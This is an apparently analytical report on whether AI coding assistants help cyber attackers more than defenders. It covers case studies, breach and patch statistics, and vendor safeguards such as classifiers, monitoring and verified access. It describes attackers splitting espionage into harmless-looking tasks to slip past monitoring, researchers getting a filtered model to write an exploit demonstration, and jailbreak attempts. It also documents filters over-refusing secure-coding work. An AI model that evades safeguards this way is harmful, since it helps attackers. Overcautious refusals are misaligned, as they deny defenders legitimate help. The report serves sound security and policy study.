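These clues are good evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group bases its case for the latter on the type of flaw, an exception the programmer had built in that contradicted the program's own security rule. Conventional scanners tend to miss such contradictions because they look for crashes and dangerous handling of data, whereas language models can often spot them by reading the code. This explanation is plausible, but a person reading the code carefully could also have found the contradiction.

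The script worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Criminals often have stolen passwords, and a second login check usually protects against their use, so the flaw could still have done a lot of damage. Experienced criminals might have found or bought another exploit without AI. How much AI helped depends mainly on whether it found a flaw they would otherwise have missed.

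Attackers described in the same report also used coding help to hide attacks. Two malware families used against Ukrainian organizations contain AI-written code whose only purpose is to make the program look harmless. One of them checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing many devices. The program probably supports a network of routers and mobile connections that disguises where an attack comes from. Lohn uses this kind of infrastructure as an example of work that only attackers do, but the coding is similar to that for any program that manages a company's devices.

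A North Korean group, APT45, used AI to analyze known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked, sending thousands of repetitive requests. Google's analysts think the collection of exploits it built this way would have been impractical to manage without AI. Some malware also calls a model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a program that spies on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Google had found no app containing it in its official store. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, much of the use of AI to disguise malware is experimental, and attackers most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

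### Skill, scale and speed

The table compares the five cases. Its judgments about what AI added are rough.

| Case | Attackers' skill | Main AI tool | What AI mainly added | What limited the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls | Low to medium | General assistants | Scale, and some skill | Patched or unusual systems |
| South Korean banks | Probably low | ARTEX | Skill and scale | Reached mostly supporting systems |
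| Espionage campaign | High | Claude Code in a custom framework | Scale | Invented findings, and detection by Anthropic |
| VoidLink | High | TRAE SOLO, a general agent | Speed | Early discovery, and no known victims |
| Zero-day exploit | Probably high | Unknown model | Speed, and possibly skill | Required a valid password, and early discovery |

Coding assistants most often helped attackers by letting them reach more targets. The FortiGate intruder and the state group both reached more than they could have with the same number of people and no assistant, but only the state group could succeed against a well-defended target.

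General coding help did less to supply missing skill. The FortiGate intruder obtained programs that a low-skilled person could not have written, but could not repair them or change the plan when something went wrong. Trials find larger gains for less experienced programmers, but these findings apply only partly to attackers. A beginner at a company has colleagues who review the code and help when it fails, while the intruder had only a second chatbot. In South Korea the AI seems to have supplied the missing skill as well, though this was mostly due to a security-specific tool.

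ARTEX does nothing until its user connects a general model, so it improves whenever DeepSeek or Claude gets better at writing and running code. Tools like this also spread easily. ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on October 8, 2026, but copies remained, and by early November researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control pages open to the internet, according to the FBI. Some of those presumably belonged to legitimate testers.

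In the FortiGate case, ordinary measures such as patches and closed connections were enough to stop the attacker. Poorly defended firms find these measures hardest to keep up, and they now face intruders who once would have lacked the time to look for such firms. The measures may have mattered less against the state group, because its agent searched each target for flaws and wrote exploits for them.

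### Whom these reports leave out

All five accounts come from companies that sell AI, security products or both. The AWS report ends by recommending Amazon's security services, and CrowdStrike sells protection against the kind of attack it described. Anthropic argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the spies also make it crucial for defense. Some of the findings are awkward for the companies that published them, though. Anthropic disclosed that its own product had carried out intrusions and invented results, and Meyers told banks planning to spend more on AI defenses to fix basic weaknesses as well. These details are probably more reliable than broad claims about a new era of attacks, which attract attention and customers.

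The cases also overrepresent careless attackers. In three of the five (FortiGate, South Korea and VoidLink), investigators learned what the AI had done because the attacker left files on an open server. If equal numbers of careless and careful attackers used coding assistants, and investigators caught 20% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones, published cases would include ten careless attackers for every careful one. The low skill of the FortiGate and Korean attackers may therefore be due more to who gets caught than to who benefits from coding assistants. Check Point Research adds that capable attackers leave far fewer traces in the online forums that researchers watch.

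The way investigators recognize AI involvement creates a similar bias. A made-up severity score and comments that repeat function names are useful clues, but an attacker who knows about them can quickly delete them. Anthropic could read the state group's requests because they went through its own service. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no such record with a provider.

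Five cases are a small share even of those that companies have published. Malpedia, a catalog of malware research, lists 37 groups under a misuse report that Anthropic released in September 2026, though some of them may not have broken into computers. Companies give the most attention to cases they can call the first of their kind, so the best-documented attacks are probably not typical.

The reports also describe only the attackers' gains. If an administrator uses an assistant to close an exposed login page and an intruder then skips that company, nobody writes a report about it. People using the same assistants may have done some of the software patching and closed some of the connections that defeated the FortiGate intruder, but the intruder's notes would show only that the attack had failed.

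## What figures on breaches, exploits and patches show

Yearly statistics cover thousands of incidents, including attacks by people who left no record of using AI, and some also measure how quickly defenders fix flaws. If coding assistants have helped one side much more than the other, these figures should eventually show it. The table lists how each figure should change in that case, and an unrelated cause that could produce a similar change.

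| Figure | If attackers gain more | If defenders gain more | Unrelated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches | Rises | Falls | Better detection, or a new reporting law |
| Share of breaches that start from an exploited flaw | Rises | Falls | A change in other ways in, such as phishing |
| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Shrinks | Grows | Researchers publish working demonstrations sooner |
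| Time to patch | Grows, if new flaws swamp the people who patch | Shrinks | One year's flaws are harder to patch |
| Ransom payments | Rise | Fall | More victims refuse to pay |
| Zero-days that attackers use | Rise | Fall | Investigators catch more of them |

Coding agents were almost absent from GitHub at the end of 2024 and spread during 2025, so a comparison of those two years covers only the early part of their adoption. Full-year figures for 2026 don't exist yet.

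### The newest yearly figures

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, pools cases from its own investigators, other security firms and the police. Its 2026 report analyzes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The report covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google company that victims hire after a break-in. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), reports Google's count of zero-days.

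| Figure | Publisher | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches that started from an exploited flaw | Verizon | 20% | 31% |
| Known exploited flaws that organizations fully fixed | Verizon | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | Verizon | 32 days | 43 days |
| Zero-days that attackers used | Google | 78 | 90 |
| Median time before anyone noticed an intruder | Mandiant | 11 days | 14 days |
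| Intrusions that victims detected themselves | Mandiant | 43% | 52% |
| New malware families | Mandiant | 632 | 714 |

Every row except the one on victims' own detection moved in the attackers' favor. The largest change is in the share of breaches in Verizon's data that began with an exploited flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in. But the share can rise even if the number of such breaches doesn't. Suppose 20 of 100 breaches start from exploited flaws. If the other 80 fall to 45, the share becomes 31% while the number stays at 20. If the others stay at 80, the number has to rise by 80%, to 36, for the share to reach 31%.

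Mandiant found that 32% of the intrusions whose starting point it could identify began with an exploit. Exploits have been the most common starting point in its data for six years running. That run began in 2020, before coding assistants went on sale, so AI didn't start it. In IBM's 2026 index, exploits account for 40% of incidents, according to ComplexDiscovery. The companies see different victims and classify attacks differently, so the gaps between their figures mean little.

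Neither Verizon nor Mandiant blames AI for most attacks in 2025. Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to help from AI, though they expect newer models to make the problem worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, writes that most successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures.

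### What distorts the patching figures

Verizon's patching data come from Qualys, a company whose software scans customers' machines for known flaws. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts more than a billion records across four yearly reports. The data cover flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been used by attackers. CyberScoop reports that the latest sample has more than 13,000 organizations. All of them pay for scanning, so they probably patch better than most.

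A flaw counts as "fully fixed" only when a company has patched every affected machine, so patching 999 of 1,000 counts the same as patching none. The 43-day median probably covers only completed fixes, since a median across all flaws couldn't be calculated if organizations fully fixed only 26% of them. A longer median could even reflect progress, if organizations finished some difficult old repairs.

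Defenders patched more than the year before, but the number of flaws to patch grew faster. Security Point Break counts each flaw on each machine as one instance. It reports that organizations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances, about 30% more than the year before, while the total number of instances rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. AI-written code can't explain much of this growth, because most of the code with these flaws predates coding agents.

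### Exploits, zero-days and time to detection

Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at −7 days, which means that attackers began on average a week before the patch came out. The mean alone doesn't establish Kutscher's conclusion that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists. It would also be −7 if attackers exploited nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it.

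The figure can also fall when defenders improve. Suppose organizations start installing patches so quickly that attackers stop exploiting patched flaws. The nine patched flaws then drop out of the average, which falls to −115 days, even though attackers now exploit only a tenth as many flaws.

Google's zero-day counts don't show a clear trend. There were 100 in 2023, before coding agents, then 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues see the total settling between 60 and 100. If zero-days occurred independently at a steady rate of about 84 a year, the yearly count would typically differ from that average by about 9, so the rise of 12 from 2024 to 2025 is unremarkable. Financially motivated groups used 10, 5 and 9 in the three years, so their count was also highest in 2023.

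These counts include only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed. Phone zero-days rose from 9 to 15 partly because researchers recovered more complete chains of exploits, where earlier they might have found only one exploit in a chain. Browser zero-days fell to under 10% of the total, and Charrier and colleagues think more secure browsers and stealthier attackers could both be responsible. Routers and other devices at the edge of a network seldom run detection software, so the 14 zero-days found there are probably an undercount.

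The median time before anyone noticed an intruder fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023 and has since risen to 14. When victims found the intruder themselves, it took 9 days in 2025, down from 10 in 2024. When an outsider such as the police told them, it took 25 days, up from 11. Mandiant attributes the overall rise to long espionage operations and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities, each of which had a median of 122 days. A change in the mix of cases can therefore lengthen the overall figure even if defenders are no slower.

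The count of new malware families, which rose 13%, is the figure in the table most closely related to coding. Mandiant groups programs into a family when they share enough code. An attacker who has an assistant write each program from scratch, instead of adapting an old one, would therefore create more families without carrying out more attacks. Google may also have found more families because it looked harder.

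Attacks for money fell from 35% to 30% of Mandiant's investigations, but this doesn't rule out a surge of criminals using AI, because small firms, which cheaper attacks would reach first, rarely hire Mandiant. Government surveys such as the UK's include small firms, but firms can report only the breaches they noticed. Totals of ransom payments are also incomplete, because analysts compile them by tracing cryptocurrency to addresses they already recognize. These totals also depend on whether victims have working backups and are willing to pay, as well as on how many attacks succeed.

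### Flaws found and fixed through Project Glasswing

The most detailed figures on the defenders' side come from Project Glasswing. It used a general model for security work, with expert reviewers and special software, so it is only partly relevant to everyday coding help. It is most relevant to the work after a vulnerability is found, when ordinary developers have to write, review and release the fix.

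Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with running counts of the flaws its own scans found in open-source software. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a copy of the dashboard's text sent to a security mailing list.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
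| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about 3 a day. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch everything outstanding, even with no new reports. But many of the reports probably need no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those may be false. Maintainers may also decline to fix a real bug that attackers can't reach.

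Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. Curl's maintainers likewise judged most of the scanner's findings real but accepted few as vulnerabilities. The same page says several totals fell between October and November because Anthropic had counted many duplicates of its own findings. The growth in reports since May may therefore be slightly off, depending on how many duplicates the May figure contained.

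VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, gives a much lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger withholds most details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, which may explain why the dashboard's total is nearly three times as high. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found the criticism partly justified and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. He also points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

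VulnCheck also found 442 published vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's 93,450. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but few would be exploited either way if they were fixed before criminals noticed them. Credit for the fixes is uncertain too, because VulnCheck notes that some patches came out before Anthropic had reported the flaw, and that another company, AISLE, had already supplied a fix for a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

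Companies seem to patch their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic's May update reports that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The number of customers is unknown, as is how many flaws they would have patched without the tool.

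By May, about 50 of the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Epoch AI, a research group, found that 21 large organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious vulnerabilities in June 2026 as in any month before the Mythos announcement. It warns that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the increase.

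None of these figures shows whether teams with coding assistants patch faster than teams without them. The closest evidence is Mosk's finding that Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws without taking longer to fix them. If the extra flaws were about as hard to fix as the others, the firms produced many more patches, even though they didn't finish each one sooner.

### Why it is hard to separate AI from other causes

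Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in recorded attacks may come from attackers using AI or from defenders detecting more. Suppose 1,000 intrusions occur in each of two years, and companies detect 50% of them in the first year and 60% in the second. Recorded attacks would rise by 20%, from 500 to 600, even though the number of actual attacks stayed the same. If AI improved the detection, the rise would reflect a gain for defenders, though it could be mistaken for a gain for attackers.

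Some changes that look like the work of AI have a simpler explanation. Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that this is because the first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware during the break-in.

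Even when AI helps attackers, it may not be helping with code. Voice phishing was the second most common way into the networks Mandiant investigated in 2025, at 11%. An AI that writes a convincing phone script or imitates a voice helps with this more than a coding assistant does.

Disclosure rules also change partway through a data series. In November 2026, Anthropic cut the time it gives maintainers before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Vendors who hurry to meet the shorter deadlines will shorten the measured time to patch in 2027, whatever tools they use. The flaws they don't fix in time will become public sooner, which could also shorten the time to exploitation.

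### A design that could isolate coding help

Companies adopt coding assistants at different times, so researchers could compare firms that already have one with firms that don't yet. The simplest outcome to measure is how long each firm takes to patch the same flaw, announced on the same day. With invented numbers, suppose adopters' patching time goes from 40 to 44 days while other firms' goes from 42 to 54. The estimated effect is the adopters' change minus the others':

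(44 − 40) − (54 − 42) = −8 days

Both groups got slower, so a yearly average would suggest the tool had failed. Comparing the groups suggests the tool saved 8 days, provided they would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is doubtful if well-run firms adopt first. A fairer test would randomly assign the dates on which groups get the tool, for example as a large company gives licenses to its departments in stages.

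Breaches are much harder to use as the outcome because they are rare. If 5% of firms suffer a serious breach each year and the tool cuts that to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Attackers also move on to easier targets. Suppose two equal groups of firms each have 10 breaches a year, and after one group adopts the tool, it has 8 and the other has 12. The tool would appear to have prevented 4 breaches, when it only moved 2 from one group to the other.

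Researchers have used parts of this design. Demirer et al. and Agarwal et al. matched adopters with similar developers or projects, but neither measured patching times or breaches. Mosk measured fixes and exploited flaws, but Anthropic chose which firms got access, and the Chinese and Russian firms in the comparison work under different disclosure rules. No study appears to have linked the adoption of ordinary coding assistants to patching times or breaches. The records for such a study exist, since AI companies know when each customer started and scanning companies like Qualys know when each machine was patched.

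A sudden loss of access to AI tools would be another test. Users in Italy lost ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the country's privacy regulator. If a country lost access to a coding agent in the same way, researchers could check whether its firms fell behind firms in neighboring countries on patching. Some users would get around the block, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

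This works badly for attackers, who hide where they are and can reach victims anywhere. AI companies could instead study what happens after they ban an attacker, such as the state espionage group that Anthropic banned. Investigators often know some of a group's servers, so they could check whether its activity falls. Any drop would show only how much better the banned tool was than the attacker's next choice, and groups that can switch to an open-weight model may hardly slow down.

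## Deployment policy for coding assistants

AI companies try to help defenders more than attackers by banning accounts, filtering requests, checking who their users are, and giving some defenders new models early. Much of this would be unnecessary if a company could build a model that writes excellent code but can't hack.

### Separating hacking skill from coding skill

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, became good at hacking through training in coding, reasoning and working independently, although Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. This fits the overlap that Guo and colleagues describe between the skills needed to repair software and those needed to attack it.

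A developer can try to remove hacking skill during training or avoid teaching it, and Anthropic has tried both. It released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. ITPro quotes the company as saying it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower hacking skill more than other skills. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 still improved greatly at coding, but the coding results can't show how much hacking skill Anthropic removed.

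Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* acknowledges that Opus 5 still improved substantially at hacking because it became more capable in general. The table gives results that Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July 2026, from tests with the safeguards switched off. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
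|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw and caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Same targets, full control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-step attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

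Opus 5 built six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had avoided cyber training for both. Avoiding such training therefore doesn't keep a model's exploit-writing skill from improving.

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turned far fewer of them into full exploits, and it beat every other model on one of the coding tests Anthropic reported. Defenders would want this kind of gap because a developer has to find a flaw to fix it but seldom needs a finished exploit. However, the gap did not extend to attacks on simulated company networks, where the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 5 about as capable as the Mythos models.

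The gap also closed quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Opus 5.5 is a general model that anyone can buy for coding, though filters limit its cyber use.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen exploit benchmarks into one index, which placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. The size of the advance in finding flaws was unclear. Glasswing's partners found many more flaws, but Anthropic had also given them up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on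 that budget. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

Rules for finding flaws could differ from rules for building exploits, because models that anyone could use were already good at finding flaws, while reliable exploit-building was new. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and join those parts into a complete attack. They give the jump in exploit-building as a main reason for limiting the model's release.

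### Open release with account monitoring

The least restrictive policy is to sell the assistant to everyone, log their requests, and ban anyone who uses it for attacks. Honest programmers hardly notice this. Monitoring can also reveal a pattern that no single request shows, as it did with the state group that split its espionage into harmless-looking tasks.

Retaining traffic for safety monitoring burdens customers with confidential code. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days. It says it uses the records only for safety, logs every time a person looks at them, and deletes them after that period in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule arrived alongside a US government plan to see frontier models before release, so customers now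 have to consider safety monitoring and government visibility together. A company that has promised its clients not to let anyone else store their data may have to choose a different model, such as Opus 5, which has no such retention requirement for ordinary users.

Monitoring is weakest against quick attacks. If a company needs five days to notice and ban an attacker, the ban cuts off 25 days of help to a 30-day operation but none to one that lasts an afternoon. Some of the ARTEX intrusions the FBI described took under three hours. A banned attacker can also open another account or switch to another company's model.

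### Filters that block or redirect requests

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organizations and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request or answer, the weaker Opus 4.8 responds instead, and the user is told. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including those flagged for biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities.

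Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the Fable 5 filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, hiding from antivirus software, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, testing a network by breaking in, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large share |
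| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Most general coding help is in the last row. Putting thousands of configuration settings into a table is ordinary IT work for an administrator, and the filter can't distinguish that request from the same request by an intruder who has the files. The filter blocks help with the specialized parts of an attack but not with the rest.

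Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the filter's effect. Coding takes up 60% of the hypothetical lone attacker's job, so an assistant that makes coding three times as fast makes the whole job 1.67 times as fast. Suppose the filter blocks help with a third of that coding. The job then takes 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4/3 = 0.73 of its original time, a speed-up of 1.36. If the filter also mistakenly blocks help with 5% of the software vendor's coding, the vendor's speed-up falls only from 1.25 to 1.23. With these invented figures, the filter favors defenders, provided the attacker can't get the blocked help elsewhere.

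Anthropic deliberately makes the filter block some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls the safety margin. A user who tricks the filter slightly should then reach only the harmless material in this margin, not the dangerous material beyond it.

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government responded on June 12, three days after the launch, with export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

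While the controls were in force, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the test is easy to repeat. If the finding is right, the suspension took the model away from defenders without taking any capability away from attackers. Anthropic's improved filter now blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

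Filters have held up fairly well against attempts to bypass them. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty program on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak (a prompt that unlocks a range of harmful help), although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. For Opus 5, a team with about 100 hours completed one harmful task, using a method it did not expect to work on other tasks. These filters matter because the models themselves may refuse less. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding agent without its extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

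### Why most flagged requests may be innocent

Even an accurate filter mostly stops innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of every million coding requests come from attackers seeking help with an attack. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 950 attack requests and 19,980 legitimate ones.

- Harmful requests flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
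- Innocent requests flagged: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980

Of the 20,930 flagged requests, 95.5% are innocent. The table shows what happens when the company adjusts the filter, or when attackers are rarer.

| Case | Harmful requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 950 | 19,980 | 95.5% |
| Wider filter (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 990 | 49,950 | 98.1% |
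| Narrower filter (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.3%) | 900 | 2,997 | 76.9% |
| Starting filter, but only 100 harmful requests | 95 | 19,998 | 99.5% |

The wider filter stops 40 more harmful requests than the starting filter and interrupts about 30,000 more innocent ones, or roughly 750 for each additional harmful request stopped.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time the flags waste and how much harm they prevent. At the starting point, the filter interrupts 21 innocent users for every attacker. If each interruption wastes two minutes, stopping one harmful request takes 42 minutes of other people's time. That is a small loss if the request would have led to a working exploit that the attacker couldn't get elsewhere, but it brings no benefit if another model would have answered the request.

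If a filter flags 5% of sessions and one session in a thousand is harmful, at most 2% of the flagged sessions can be harmful, even if the filter catches every harmful one.

Defenders also receive a disproportionate share of the false flags, because their requests resemble an attacker's. In the starting example, if security staff send 1% of all requests and the filter wrongly flags 40% of theirs, they receive a fifth of all false flags. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found this problem among students defending live systems, before Fable 5 existed. SC Media collected complaints after Fable 5's launch. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said the model refused anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the filter.

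Two frustrated experts made these remarks in the first days of a release, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. But secure coding is on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so the second complaint describes a clear mistake by the company's standard. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users find the safeguards too broad, and it warns people who use Fable 5 and 5.1 for routine security work to expect many of their requests to go to a weaker model.

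Anthropic has since both loosened and tightened its filters. It expected Opus 5's filter to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. For Opus 5.5, it temporarily widened the safety margin because the model was more capable, while it worked to reduce false flags. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 is the first model in Anthropic's mid-priced line to ship with cyber safeguards. Sonnet 5.5 beat the company's flagship on one test of coding agents.

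### Verified access for security workers

A thief and a security tester hired by a bank can both ask a coding assistant to build an exploit, so filtering by the request alone can block the tester or help the thief. Verified access instead depends on who the user is. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, approved defenders get fewer refusals but still may not steal data, make malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

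Anthropic divides its scheme into three tiers. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | User limit | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, building exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
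| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None set; the US government takes part |

Verification helps because harmful requests should be rare among verified users. If only one in 100,000 of their requests is harmful, the starting filter would interrupt more than 2,000 innocent requests for each harmful one it caught. At that rate, lifting most blocks for verified users would reduce safety only slightly and prevent many needless interruptions.

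The program does place burdens on applicants. Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization seeking Defense Access must already use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from December 15. Most businesses in the UK survey lacked two-factor authentication, so many small firms would have to improve their security before they could qualify for better tools. A testing firm needs separate approval before using its access on clients' systems. Everyday secure coding doesn't require the program, so a hospital technician who installs patches loses nothing by staying out.

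Verification confirms who someone is but not what they will do later, so a dishonest employee passes the same check as an honest one. It also makes a company's account more attractive to steal, which is presumably why Anthropic requires short-lived keys. Security Boulevard's *The Wall Around Claude 4.7 Does Not Extend to Dread* (2026), a post by the security firm Suzu Labs, asks who decides which defenders deserve access to frontier AI. Anthropic has since published detailed criteria, but it still decides who gets access and can withdraw it at its own discretion.

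Small organizations may do better by getting AI help through security vendors. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a program that lets approved security companies build GPT-5.5, with its trusted access, into the products and services they sell. A firm with no security staff could then benefit without applying for access itself.

### Early access for defenders

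Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. It began on April 7, 2026, with the Linux Foundation, companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic's filters did not block these users, according to *Section 3*, a copy of the cyber chapter from Mythos Preview's system card.

The head start helps only with flaws that defenders can fix before attackers get an equally good tool. Suppose a partner finds a flaw on the first day, the software's maker takes 90 days to release a fix, and a customer takes another 43 days, the median in Verizon's data, to install it everywhere. That customer is protected after 133 days, which is too late if attackers get an equivalent model after about 120 days. If the maker needs only 30 days, the customer is protected after 73 days, which is in time.

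It is hard to say when a head start ends. Nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with exploit-building blocked. The head start over attackers lasts until they can get past the filters or find an unfiltered model of similar skill. Most organizations outside the program depended on the partners to find and fix flaws for them, and volunteer maintainers got reports faster than they could handle them.

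### Safer code by default

The policies described so far are all meant to limit what attackers can get from assistants. Makers of assistants can also reduce security flaws in the work of programmers who never think about security. Sun and colleagues' results support an automatic review after each task, which would help people who don't know to ask for one.

Anthropic lets every Opus 5 user search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5's filter had blocked much of that work. Opus 5 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is how most commercial software is distributed. Anthropic reasons that people with a program's source code are mostly its developers, while someone probing the compiled version is more likely to be an attacker.

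This rule is sensible for a bank's private software. It does little for open-source projects such as curl, because attackers can read the code as easily as maintainers can. The rule helps both sides find flaws in these projects, and the defenders' advantage depends on how quickly they fix what they find.

Safer defaults burden people less than filters or identity checks do, because nobody has to prove anything. However, they use computing time, and programmers would learn to ignore a review that raises too many false alarms. Safer defaults also do not affect old code already in use unless someone runs the assistant on it.

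### Models that no company controls

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the maker's filters, identity checks or monitoring. Agent software can also run on another company's model. For example, the attacker behind some of the South Korean bank intrusions ran Claude Code on other companies' models. The rules a company sets for its own model don't apply when someone runs its agent software on another company's model.

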